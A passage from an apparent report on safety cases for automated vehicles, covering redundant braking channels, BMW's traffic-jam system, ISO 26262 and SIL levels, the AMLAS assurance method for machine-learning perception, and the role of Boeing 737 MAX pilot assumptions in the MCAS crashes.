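Shared causes are common. According to Werling and colleagues, radar and laser sensors can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background, so both of the shuttle's channels might fail to detect someone standing still in the road. Rain also shortens the distance at which sensors detect people and makes the road slippery. Using different types of sensor reduces the dependence between channels but seldom removes it.

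The operator would have great difficulty measuring the 5% directly. On average, the main channel would have to miss 20 pedestrians for one of those misses to have a cause that also blinded the backup. That would take 200,000 encounters with pedestrians, or 20 million hours of ordinary driving. In practice, engineers have to look for causes that could blind both channels and reproduce them on purpose.

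### BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW dealt with this problem for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They simplified the examples and changed the numbers, so the figures illustrate the method but are little evidence about the actual car.

In the main example, a car has stopped between two lanes. The vehicle ahead of the BMW steers around it, and the BMW has to react. If this happens once every 50 hours, failing to react always leads to a collision, and one in ten of these collisions is fatal, a system that never reacted would cause two deaths per 1,000 hours. The engineers allow one death per billion hours for this scenario, so the system may fail at most once in two million encounters. Even so, the table in ISO 26262 gives the requirement only ASIL B, the second-lowest grade, because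 it classes the situation as uncommon.

Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track. The proposed design therefore has three channels, based on a camera, a radar and a laser sensor. It brakes when at least two channels request it, so one faulty channel can neither prevent nor trigger an emergency stop.

Suppose the channels miss the stopped car 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test encounters. Zero misses doesn't show that the first channel never fails, so Werling and colleagues add one to the number of failures and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels are independent, at least two of them will miss the car in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Demonstrating that figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many. Testing the channels separately is only a valid substitute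 if they are independent, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is still about 20 times the permitted failure rate.

ISO 26262 sometimes lets engineers develop redundant channels to a lower ASIL than the requirement they implement, but only if each channel can meet the requirement on its own. A camera that occasionally misses a car cannot, so all the channels in the example stay at ASIL B.

To find dependencies, the engineers list everything that might affect each sensor and vary these factors on a test track. In an exercise with artificial data, 100 runs that change one factor at a time miss the effect of the stopped car's angle because they vary the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect. Testing every combination takes 96 runs and shows that the angle matters a lot at high speed. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels, because it can make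 redundant channels fail together.

The engineers then put the factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each one. They draw 100,000 random encounters from this network and calculate the injuries. In the example, they get about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. Human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this one scenario causes about seven times as many injuries as the entire system is allowed.

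If the channels fail independently, encounters in which two channels miss the car completely could account for only about a fifth of these injuries. Most of the injuries must then come from late detection, and a model that counted only hits and misses would have left those injuries out.

The concept therefore fails, and the engineers change it. Speed is the main cause of injuries, and more accurate control of the car would hardly help. A shorter reaction delay would cause more false braking, and a lower top speed would make the feature much less useful. But the fleet data show that cars end up between lanes because traffic in the next lane has backed up. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the BMW may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane, which requires no better sensors, and adjust the limit until the risk fits the risk budget.

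The process is persuasive because the analysis could show that the design was inadequate. A safety case in which every calculation succeeds on the first attempt should make a reviewer suspicious.

### From missed frames to collisions

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes a sample claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. These claims don't show how many crashes a better detector would prevent. An older proposal, *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), aims to supply the part of the argument that connects a component's performance to the vehicle's safety.

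The central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a dangerous situation with the sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. The crash rate is the product of how often the situation occurs, how likely the errors are in that situation, and how likely a crash is after those errors. The approach excludes harmless mistakes, such as missing a parked car in a side street.

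In a case study by Salay and colleagues, a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h, the same as the shuttle's, approaches a stopped car. Its laser-based detector processes ten frames per second, and its software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to work out that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for about half a second would cause a crash. That is another five frames, so for a crash to happen, the detector must miss the car in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts at most 55.

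On a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 during an approach is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000.

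Nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the dataset contained only 67 suitable crowded frames, so the allowance for sampling error was large. The cheapest way to improve this safety case would be to collect more crowded frames, which would not require changing the detector.

The final result is an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, the bound is about 0.008 per hour, or one crash every 126 hours. The true rate is probably much lower, since Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and counted any 14 misses as a crash, but the bound is still too high to support the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A reader who overlooked the units might think the per-frame figure was close to that target.

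The calculation also has the same weakness as the shuttle's two channels. Salay and colleagues admit that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. If this were true of one stopped car in 1,000, those cars alone would raise the chance of a crash per approach to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated figure.

The structure of the argument is the lasting part of this work, because it stays the same when engineers retrain the detector. They repeat the tests at the bottom of the argument and recalculate the figures above them. Anyone who doubts the result can also see exactly which assumption to challenge.

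### The hazards nobody listed

These calculations cover only the hazards on the list, and critics object that no one can ever show that a list for an open environment is complete. People who write such lists agree: Hawkins and colleagues say an urban street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to specify them all in detail, and Werling and colleagues know of no screening method for which anyone can claim completeness, even for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams.

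The objection is correct, and a safety case that claims a complete list of hazards is not defensible. Salay and colleagues suggest a better approach, adding a separate claim that crashes from unlisted hazards stay below a stated bound. As possible evidence, they mention a list of pre-crash scenarios from the American road safety agency NHTSA that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, leaving 0.6% for everything else. They acknowledge that this applies data about human drivers to automated ones. That is a weak basis, because a driverless vehicle can crash in ways that people rarely do, for example by stopping suddenly for an obstacle that does not exist.

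One reply to the objection is to restrict the ODD. A shuttle that stays out of snow and fog and keeps to mapped streets will meet fewer surprises. The restriction works only if the shuttle can tell when it is about to leave its ODD and respond properly, as Ciuffo and colleagues emphasise. The operator can also define tighter limits for when something breaks. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and carries its passengers to a safe place at low speed. But an operator can choose the roads and the weather more easily than the people, so the shuttle may still meet a man carrying a large mirror across a mapped street in dry weather.

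Engineers can also search for scenarios more systematically by describing the world in layers, such as the road, the weather and the other road users, and combining entries from each layer. Ciuffo and colleagues use this method to aim for sufficient coverage of all "reasonably foreseeable" situations. Another car might brake normally or unreasonably hard, or, in an extremely unlikely case, cut in and brake fully on a clear, fast road. The method can only combine entries already in the layers, so no scenario will include a mobility scooter if nobody has entered one. But reviewers can read a list of entries and notice what is missing, which they could not do with millions of scenarios.

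Developers can also keep looking for problems once the vehicles are in service. At BMW, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every emergency stop that the system makes, anywhere in the fleet, when the driver does not take over. If these stops cluster unexpectedly on a stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes two further methods. Engineers can attach safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are quantities measured in operation, to the claims in the safety case to notice when an assumption stops holding. They can also draw a graph of the capabilities that each driving task depends on, which helps the vehicle monitor its own performance.

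Monitoring can reveal an unlisted hazard too late, since the first sign may be an injury. It works best when the operator tracks events that are much more common than collisions. With the invented figures above, in a fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day, the main channel would miss a pedestrian and the backup would prevent the collision about once every three and a half months. Each time, the operator should find out why the main channel failed and whether the same cause could have made the backup miss the pedestrian too.

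## Showing that the development approach is sound

The calculations behind the shuttle's safety concept hold only if the shuttle, once built, matches that concept. It may fail to match for many reasons. Whoever wrote the braking requirement may have assumed an empty shuttle, although a full one takes longer to stop. A programmer may compare a distance in metres with one in centimetres. Labellers may draw a box around only the visible half of a man behind a parked car, which trains the detector to place him further from the road than he is. A bug in the simulator may give wet roads the grip of dry ones. Even without these errors, a later software update may delay braking by 0.4 seconds. At 40 km/h the shuttle travels 4.4 metres in that time, which is more than its 4-metre margin on a wet road.

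Engineers call an error systematic when it is present in every shuttle in the fleet and causes a failure whenever the right conditions come up. A random failure, such as a worn brake pad, affects one shuttle, and a backup can take over. A second computer running the same software doesn't protect against a systematic error, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment. The main defence is the development approach, so the safety case has to show that this approach kept most systematic errors out and caught most of the rest.

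### What the argument has to establish

A reviewer should be able to trace the goal of not striking a crossing pedestrian to the requirement to detect people at 25 metres, and then to the software that implements it and the tests that check it. This traceability should also work in reverse, because code that traces back to no requirement does something nobody asked for. A link in a database shows only that someone connected two items, so the reviewer has to open a few links and check whether each test exercises its requirement.

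The safety case also needs evidence that the people are competent and the tools are reliable. Training records help to show competence, but a certificate in software testing doesn't qualify someone to judge how pedestrians behave in the rain. A tool needs evidence if an error in it could introduce a fault into the shuttle or hide one. This includes simulators, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria under the new UN rules.

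Configuration control means knowing which versions of the software, data and hardware belong together. Without it, engineers can test one version of the detector and install another. Independent checks are necessary because an author who has misunderstood a requirement will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing the work.

All this has to cover the product's whole life, and work on the safety argument should start early. *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2025) found that several published processes place the argument at the end of development, even where the publications describe it as continuous work. Drawing on earlier research, the paper warns that a team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. In the process the paper proposes, engineers turn a general framework into a specific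 argument through successive revisions, then use field data after release to check that the argument still holds.

The proposal is based on a reading of the literature, not a comparison of projects that did and didn't work this way, but its reasoning is sound. A shuttle team that drafts its argument in the first month will notice that it has no plan for finding out how well the detector works in low sun, while a team that waits until the last month will be tempted to leave low sun out of the argument.

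### What an integrity level warrants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable failure rates. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, reproduce the figures for functions that work continuously:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion |
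| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million |

On this scale, the shuttle's target of at most 10⁻⁸ failures to brake per hour belongs to SIL 4. Car makers' ASIL grades serve the same purpose.

Engineers can check such figures for hardware, because parts corrode and wear out at rates they can find from tests and industry databases. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, not wear, and according to Habli and colleagues, testing before release generally can't demonstrate a failure rate lower than one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that establishing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 114,155 years of testing.

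The standards therefore require developers to follow a stricter process at higher levels instead, with more objectives to meet or more independent checking. The reasoning is that a very dangerous failure must be very rare, that such rarity calls for SIL 4, that SIL 4 calls for certain methods, and that because the team used those methods, failures will be very rare. The steps leading to the conclusion are matters of definition or record, but the conclusion is a prediction about how the software will behave, and little evidence supports it.

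DO-178B, the predecessor of today's guidelines for airliner software, warned that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Habli and colleagues also quote the safety specialists Felix Redmill and John McDermid. Redmill described the processes for each SIL as the product of value judgements and pointed out that a team can follow them carefully and still miss the level's target. McDermid argued in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that this assessment was not conclusive.

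If an assessor confirms that the shuttle's emergency braking meets ASIL D, a reviewer knows that the developers looked for errors with the methods the industry considers suited to its most serious risks. That makes errors less likely, but nobody can say by how much. A safety case should therefore never present "developed to ASIL D" as a measured failure rate.

### Arguing from the process or from the product

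The best reason to argue from the development process is that some errors are too rare for any test to find. A timing fault that appears once in ten million hours won't show up on a test track, but a design review or a coding rule may prevent it. Auditors can also check process evidence fairly easily. Developers of airliner software rely heavily on this evidence, and their software has an excellent record.

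But a good process can produce evidence that has little to do with the claim. Suppose the shuttle's programmers run tests that execute every line of the braking code, as a strict standard may require. The results don't show whether the shuttle brakes for a woman standing still in front of a wall, because no line of code is specific to that situation.

Habli and colleagues describe a large "inductive gap" between following a rigorous process and achieving a required failure rate. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that people often confuse. How often the software will fail is partly a matter of chance, while how confident anyone can justifiably be about that rate depends on what they know. Evidence about the process justifies more confidence but doesn't measure the failure rate.

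Their remedy is a product-based argument, whose claims are about what the software does. For each safety function, the argument includes an explanation of why particular tests and analyses show that the software performs it. The development process then plays a supporting role, as a reason to trust the test results. A lower required failure rate calls for more confidence, but there is no agreed scale for how much, so a person still has to judge when it is enough.

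The product-based approach is better, even though the gap remains. It requires the shuttle's operator to state what each test is supposed to prove about braking for pedestrians, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to dispute. But it demands more skill from both of them than a checklist would. The operator also still needs some process evidence, because a test result is worth little if nobody knows which version of the software produced it.

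### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose dividing the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the design controls each hazard, and every claim in it must be about the system or its parts. The confidence argument, which includes test plans, tool checks and staff competence, explains why anyone should believe the safety argument.

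This rule would remove the fifth claim in the shuttle's case from the main argument, because that claim is about people and procedures. It says that competent people specified, built and tested the shuttle and control every change. Its contents would move to the parts of the case where they are relevant. For example, the test engineers' qualifications would support confidence in the track tests of the detector.

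In a diagram, black squares called assurance claim points mark the places that need such support. One might sit on the link between the track tests and the claim that the detector finds people at 25 metres. Another would sit on the link to the list of hazards, where the support must show that the list suits this shuttle and these streets. A square on the step from the lower claims to the top claim would lead to an explanation of why the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the top one.

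At each of these points, the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies what remains uncertain and explains why that uncertainty is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call a gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. Their list of ways software tests can mislead shows how ordinary such gaps are. The test cases may not capture the safety requirement, or the pass criterion may be wrong. Testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and results may be corrupted before anyone analyses them.

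Naming a gap also shows reviewers where they might find evidence against the claim. In one example, a developer argues that a program always returns a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. That analysis might support the claim or refute it. A reviewer can ask how likely the analysis is to find an infinite loop, which is more productive than searching for unspecified faults.

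Separating the arguments should make cases shorter and clearer. When everything goes into one argument, writers add material just in case, and reviewers lose sight of the links to actual hazards. One objection is that evidence about evidence has no natural end. Hawkins and colleagues would stop once no reasonable observer could deny that an item counts as positive evidence. Weak evidence also meets that standard, so the case still depends mostly on the judgement that the remaining gaps are tolerable. A busy manager may also read only the safety argument, so the operator should state the largest gaps beside the top claim.

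### What changes with machine learning

Engineers often draw development as a V. The left side descends from the vehicle's requirements to the design of individual parts, and the right side climbs back up through tests that match each level. *What's Really Different with AI?* cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Careful work on the left side normally gives engineers good reason to expect a safe product, and the tests then check that expectation. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, and reading its parameters one by one won't show why it missed a pedestrian. According to the paper, machine learning is only part of the problem, because developers of a conventional system for open roads can't foresee every situation either.

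The University of York's AMLAS method is meant to restore some of the lost structure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a learned component into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the safety argument. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if problems appear at a later one. For the shuttle, the learned component is the neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

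In the first step, scoping, the team describes the shuttle, its surroundings and the detector's role, and records the safety requirements that the detector has to meet. The detector must identify and correctly locate anyone on or near the road from 25 metres away. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are right, so the safety case for the whole shuttle has to justify them.

The team can't test a network against the word "identify", so in the second stage it translates the word into measurable requirements. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the network must register people with at least 93% accuracy, and the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Robustness requirements cover different lighting and any posture. The evidence is the list of requirements and a record of how the team validated it through expert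 reviews or simulations. If the shuttle's main channel may miss only 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the operator has to explain how a network with 93% accuracy can be good enough for that channel.

Data has a stage to itself because it does much of the work that a specification does for ordinary software. The team writes requirements for four properties:

- Relevance: the pictures come from a camera mounted where the shuttle's camera will be, on streets like those in its district.
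- Completeness: they cover the conditions in the ODD, including night and rain.
- Accuracy: the labels are right, including those for people who are partly hidden.
- Balance: no important group or condition is badly under-represented.

Each property is harder to achieve than it sounds. In one medical example, replacing a majority vote among three eye specialists with a process for resolving their disagreements cut the same model's errors by 30%. Another model, for detecting acute kidney failure, learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. For completeness, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a road-sign detector with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, but the development team must find them and explain why they don't matter. The team also keeps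 a log of how it collected, altered and added to the data.

During training, engineers typically produce many candidate models and compare them on internal test data that they didn't use to create them. If a model does badly in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more sunny pictures. A development log records the reasons for each important choice. The final choice between models can be a safety decision, even if it doesn't look like one. One candidate may miss fewer people while another makes the shuttle brake less often when nobody is there, and whoever writes the formula for ranking them decides how much each error counts.

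The verification team then tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, and tries to make it fail. This data should include difficult combinations of conditions, such as fog lit by headlights with ice on the road, which are rare in ordinary driving. The data must stay secret because developers who know the test pictures can fix the model's errors on those pictures without fixing the general weakness. Each time a model fails and the developers learn why, the next model is a little better prepared for that particular test, so the operator should replace the data after a few rounds.

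Every requirement needs at least one verification activity, and the team has to log how it kept the data secret. Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing, but it can be hard to apply. For example, a proof that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 is only weak evidence about how the network behaves in rain.

In the deployment stage, the team installs the model in the shuttle and tests the two together in defined scenarios. It also predicts the model's errors and designs the shuttle to tolerate them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest compensating for a network that is right only 80% of the time by requiring it to detect a pedestrian in a majority of several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, just as a detector that misses an unusual-looking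 car tends to keep missing it. The evidence from this stage includes a log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results and an argument that the shuttle checks whether the assumptions it relies on, such as those about light levels, still hold. The team must repeat the stage for every update.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the software with its safety case. The case contained 34 items of evidence, even though the ODD was deliberately minimal. The team found the measures of detection performance so unintuitive that it needed internal training to use them. It also found that simulated training data is particularly weak for negative examples, meaning scenes without a pedestrian. This is unsurprising, since a simulator contains only the objects that someone has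 modelled, while a real street has many others that could be mistaken for pedestrians, such as statues and posters.

The project is good evidence that an outside team can follow the method from start to finish. It can't show that a detector that passes all six stages is safe on a real street, because SMIRK has only braked for simulated people. AMLAS is also limited in scope, focusing mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not keep learning in service.

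### Auditing the manufacturer

AMLAS deals with one component, whereas the audited safety management system that Regulation No. 185 requires covers the whole organisation. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority verifies that the manufacturer's safety policy states its principles and objectives, recognises the inherent risks of automated driving, and describes who is responsible for safety and how staff take part in a safety culture. A manufacturer could satisfy most of these checks with a well-written policy, without showing that it follows the policy in practice.

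Showing that people follow the procedures is harder. In May 2026 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a stricter rule for an older regulation on automated lane-keeping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the manufacturer would have to demonstrate that its processes, methods and tools are effective, up to date and in use, and show at least every three years that the system still complies. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the UN working party adopted amendments on safety management for that regulation in September. If the shuttle's operator released an update every month, it could release 36 between demonstrations, so it would need good internal audits.

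A proposed edit on competence, like the proposed guidance on communication channels, would have auditors ask mainly whether training plans exist. An auditor would learn more by randomly picking a recent change to the detector and following it from the first request to the installed software. If the engineers can't say who reviewed the change or which data they used to test it, the written procedure matters little.

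The European Commission's candidate amendments of October 2026 include harmonised audit provisions and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan is sensible because a systematic error is present in every vehicle in the fleet.

A proposal from the Netherlands in the same month would rely much more heavily on process, through an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, this would remove the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for authorities to reapprove a vehicle after a model update. However, the proposal faces the inductive gap. A retrained detector may do better on average but worse on children, and only tests of the new detector can reveal this. If authorities don't approve each update, the manufacturer's own safety case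 has to include those tests.

### When a single model does the driving

All six stages of AMLAS are easier when the component has a job that engineers can define separately. Scoping achieves very little for an end-to-end driving model, because the component's requirement is the same as the whole vehicle's, which is not to hit pedestrians. The model may not output a box around each person that engineers can measure. The data poses a similar problem if the model learns by imitating human drivers. A label marks where a pedestrian is, but a recording of a driver slowing down doesn't show whether the reason was the pedestrian, the traffic light or a pothole.

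Manufacturers have good reasons to want these models. Japan's paper of 2 October 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving mentions that they respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. It proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them, including whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. This is a reasonable plan that does not yet include a solution.

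Engineers could train the model to report the pedestrians it detects as well as steer the shuttle. A reviewer could inspect these reports, but the model might report a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake. The operator would therefore need evidence that the driving depends on the reports.

A more promising approach is to keep a separate emergency braking channel with requirements that engineers can trace, but that channel would have to be very reliable. In the shuttle's original design, the main channel could miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 because the backup failed only 1 time in 100. If the operator could show only that an end-to-end model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the backup could fail at most 1 time in 1,000, and the two would have to fail independently.

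## Identifying and validating assumptions

The shuttle's operator can't prove that the two braking channels fail independently, so the safety case has to include an assumption about how independent they are. It will have to include many others, and it is hard to defend unless someone has written its assumptions down and checked them.

### Kinds of assumption

Some assumptions concern the environment, for example that the street map is up to date and that heavy rain doesn't flood the underpass. Others concern how people outside the vehicle behave. The calculation of the shuttle's braking failures used an assumed rate of one pedestrian entering its path every 100 hours. The operator also relies on drivers behind the shuttle to leave enough room for it to brake hard.

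A third group of assumptions concerns passengers and remote staff. Standing passengers are supposed to hold on, and remote assistants are supposed to answer the shuttle's questions correctly and in time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom suggested in October 2026 that the UN rules might need requirements for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such requirements are worth pursuing because one mobile network failure could leave every shuttle in the district without help at once.

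Besides the independence of components, the operator assumes that the tests match real operation. The dummies must reflect radar as people do, and the software tested on the track must be the version that carries passengers. The case also depends on someone cleaning the sensors, replacing worn brake pads and realigning a camera after a minor collision.

Sorting assumptions this way helps mainly because different people know whether they are true. The perception team understands how dirt affects a camera, but only the depot manager knows how often the early shift is short a cleaner. Accident investigators examine both the technology and how it is operated. In November 2017, an automated shuttle crashed in Las Vegas on its first day of testing with passengers. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a web page from the American accident investigation agency, lists the shuttle's operational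 procedures and the capabilities of its driving system among the issues examined.

### Finding the hidden ones

To find an unstated assumption, an engineer can take each step of the argument and ask what must be true for the conclusion to follow. Suppose the shuttle stops from 40 km/h within 21 metres on a wet test track, and the conclusion in the safety case is that it will do the same on the streets of its district. For that to follow, the streets must be level like the track and at least as grippy, and the shuttle must be no heavier and its tyres no more worn than in the test.

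Nobody had mentioned slopes, but on a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces the shuttle's deceleration from 4 to about 3 metres per second squared. The shuttle needs 26 metres to stop at that rate, but its sensors detect a pedestrian at only 25. To stop in time, it must decelerate at about 3.2 metres per second squared or more. The shuttle could therefore hit someone on a steep street, even though the brake tests were accurate and the arithmetic was right.

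Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use black squares to mark where an argument needs support, and these are good places to check assumptions. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues put one on the description of the operating context, so the operator has to show that the description is good enough to support safe operation and can't treat it as background.

It also helps reviewers to work backwards by imagining that the shuttle has hit a pedestrian, even though every test result in the case is genuine, and trying to explain how. For example, a delivery firm may have started parking its vans where they block the laser sensor's view. People who would never question a brake test may think of several such explanations in an hour.

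Neither method produces a complete list of assumptions, and a complete list would be unreadable because it would include trivial ones, such as the shuttle's reliance on gravity staying constant. The assumptions worth recording are those that could plausibly be false and would weaken the safety case if they were.

### What to record

An entry for an assumption needs to state it precisely enough that it could be proved false. "Roads are in good condition" is too vague to check. The entry also lists the evidence for the assumption and the claims that depend on it, so that engineers know which parts of the case to reopen if it fails. It names an owner, who should have the authority to act, for instance by taking shuttles off a street. Finally, it describes what would happen if the assumption were false and how someone would notice.

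Here are three invented entries for the shuttle. In the outline of its safety case, claim 1 is the top claim, claim 2 concerns detection and claim 3 concerns braking.

| | Grip and slope | Pedestrian encounters | Clean sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | On every street in the ODD, in rain or dry weather, the shuttle can brake at 3.2 m/s² or more | On average, a pedestrian enters a shuttle's path at most once every 100 hours | Between daily cleanings, the sensors stay clean enough to detect a pedestrian at 25 metres |
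| Dependent claims | 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Evidence | Brake tests on wet leaves and on the steepest street | Six months of recorded drives, including school terms | Detection tests with measured amounts of dirt on the sensors |
| Owner | Head of brake engineering | Head of safety analysis | Depot manager |
| Effect if false | The shuttle may not stop within 25 metres | Failures to brake rise in proportion: an encounter every 10 hours means ten times the target rate | Detection distance shrinks, perhaps for the main channel and the backup together |
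| How someone would notice | Wheel slip in hard stops; a weekly brake test on the steepest street | A weekly count of encounters on each street | The distance at which each shuttle first detects fixed posts along its route |

The assumption about encounters is the easiest to monitor. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day should record about 100 encounters daily, so the operator would notice within days if the number doubled. The assumption about clean sensors is more worrying, because the same road spray can dirty the sensors of both channels. If the depot manager can't find enough cleaners, the assumption that the channels are independent may fail as well.

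### Checking assumptions before release

The operator can check some assumptions against existing data, for example by counting pedestrian encounters in recorded drives. The recordings have to cover the right times, since drives from July would miss the children who cross the road on their way to school in September. Other assumptions need an experiment, such as spraying dirt onto the sensors until detection at 25 metres fails.

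Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions need the most attention. Engineers vary one figure at a time and see how far it can change before the conclusion fails. The shuttle still stops in time if the detection distance falls from 25 to 21 metres, if the deceleration falls from 4 to 3.2 metres per second squared, or if the reaction time rises from 0.5 to 0.86 seconds. But if the detection distance and the deceleration are both 10% worse than assumed, the shuttle needs 22.7 metres to stop and has only 22.5. Rain can reduce both, so engineers should also test combined changes in figures that the same conditions can affect.

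Assumptions about people are the hardest to validate because an experiment has to reproduce the situation in which people will act, including whatever might distract or confuse them. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX did not reproduce that situation.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it.

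NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions Boeing made about pilots: they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure; doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column; and they would follow memorised emergency procedures. ThePrint gives the assumed timing as one second to recognise a failure and three more to react.

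Because of these assumptions, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the design, procedure and training requirements are, so a mistaken assumption about pilots could weaken all three.

Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and the company used them for all its aircraft models. Boeing also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and didn't simulate the sensor fault that could set off MCAS. On a real aircraft, that fault made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore showed how pilots reacted to one problem rather than the several they would have to recognise after a real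 fault.

In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia met this fault and took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint. The next day, with a different crew flying the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157. That crew seems to have found the switches that cut off the automatic movement, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The automatic movement was apparently switched back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted again.

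Accounts differ on how much of the hazard Boeing assessed. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could. Indonesian investigators found that the engineers had considered only three seconds of movement and no repeated activations (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). In both accounts, the assessment was inadequate. The Indonesian committee told victims' families that the assumptions about pilots, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect" (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

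Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure, to help pilots respond as Boeing had assumed they would. It intended to take further action as it learned more, but grounded the aircraft only after a second crash four months later. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the angle became too steep, and leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. The FAA (2020) required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

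This was the best remedy, because it removed the most dangerous assumption. Better tests might have shown that some pilots needed several minutes, but the design would still have required them to react within seconds. To improve the assessment of other airliners, the NTSB also recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had already noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

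The Lion Air aircraft also depended on an assumption about maintenance. A repairer had miscalibrated its replacement sensor, and nobody noticed. The sensor's maintenance manual now includes a final independent check.

### Monitoring assumptions after release

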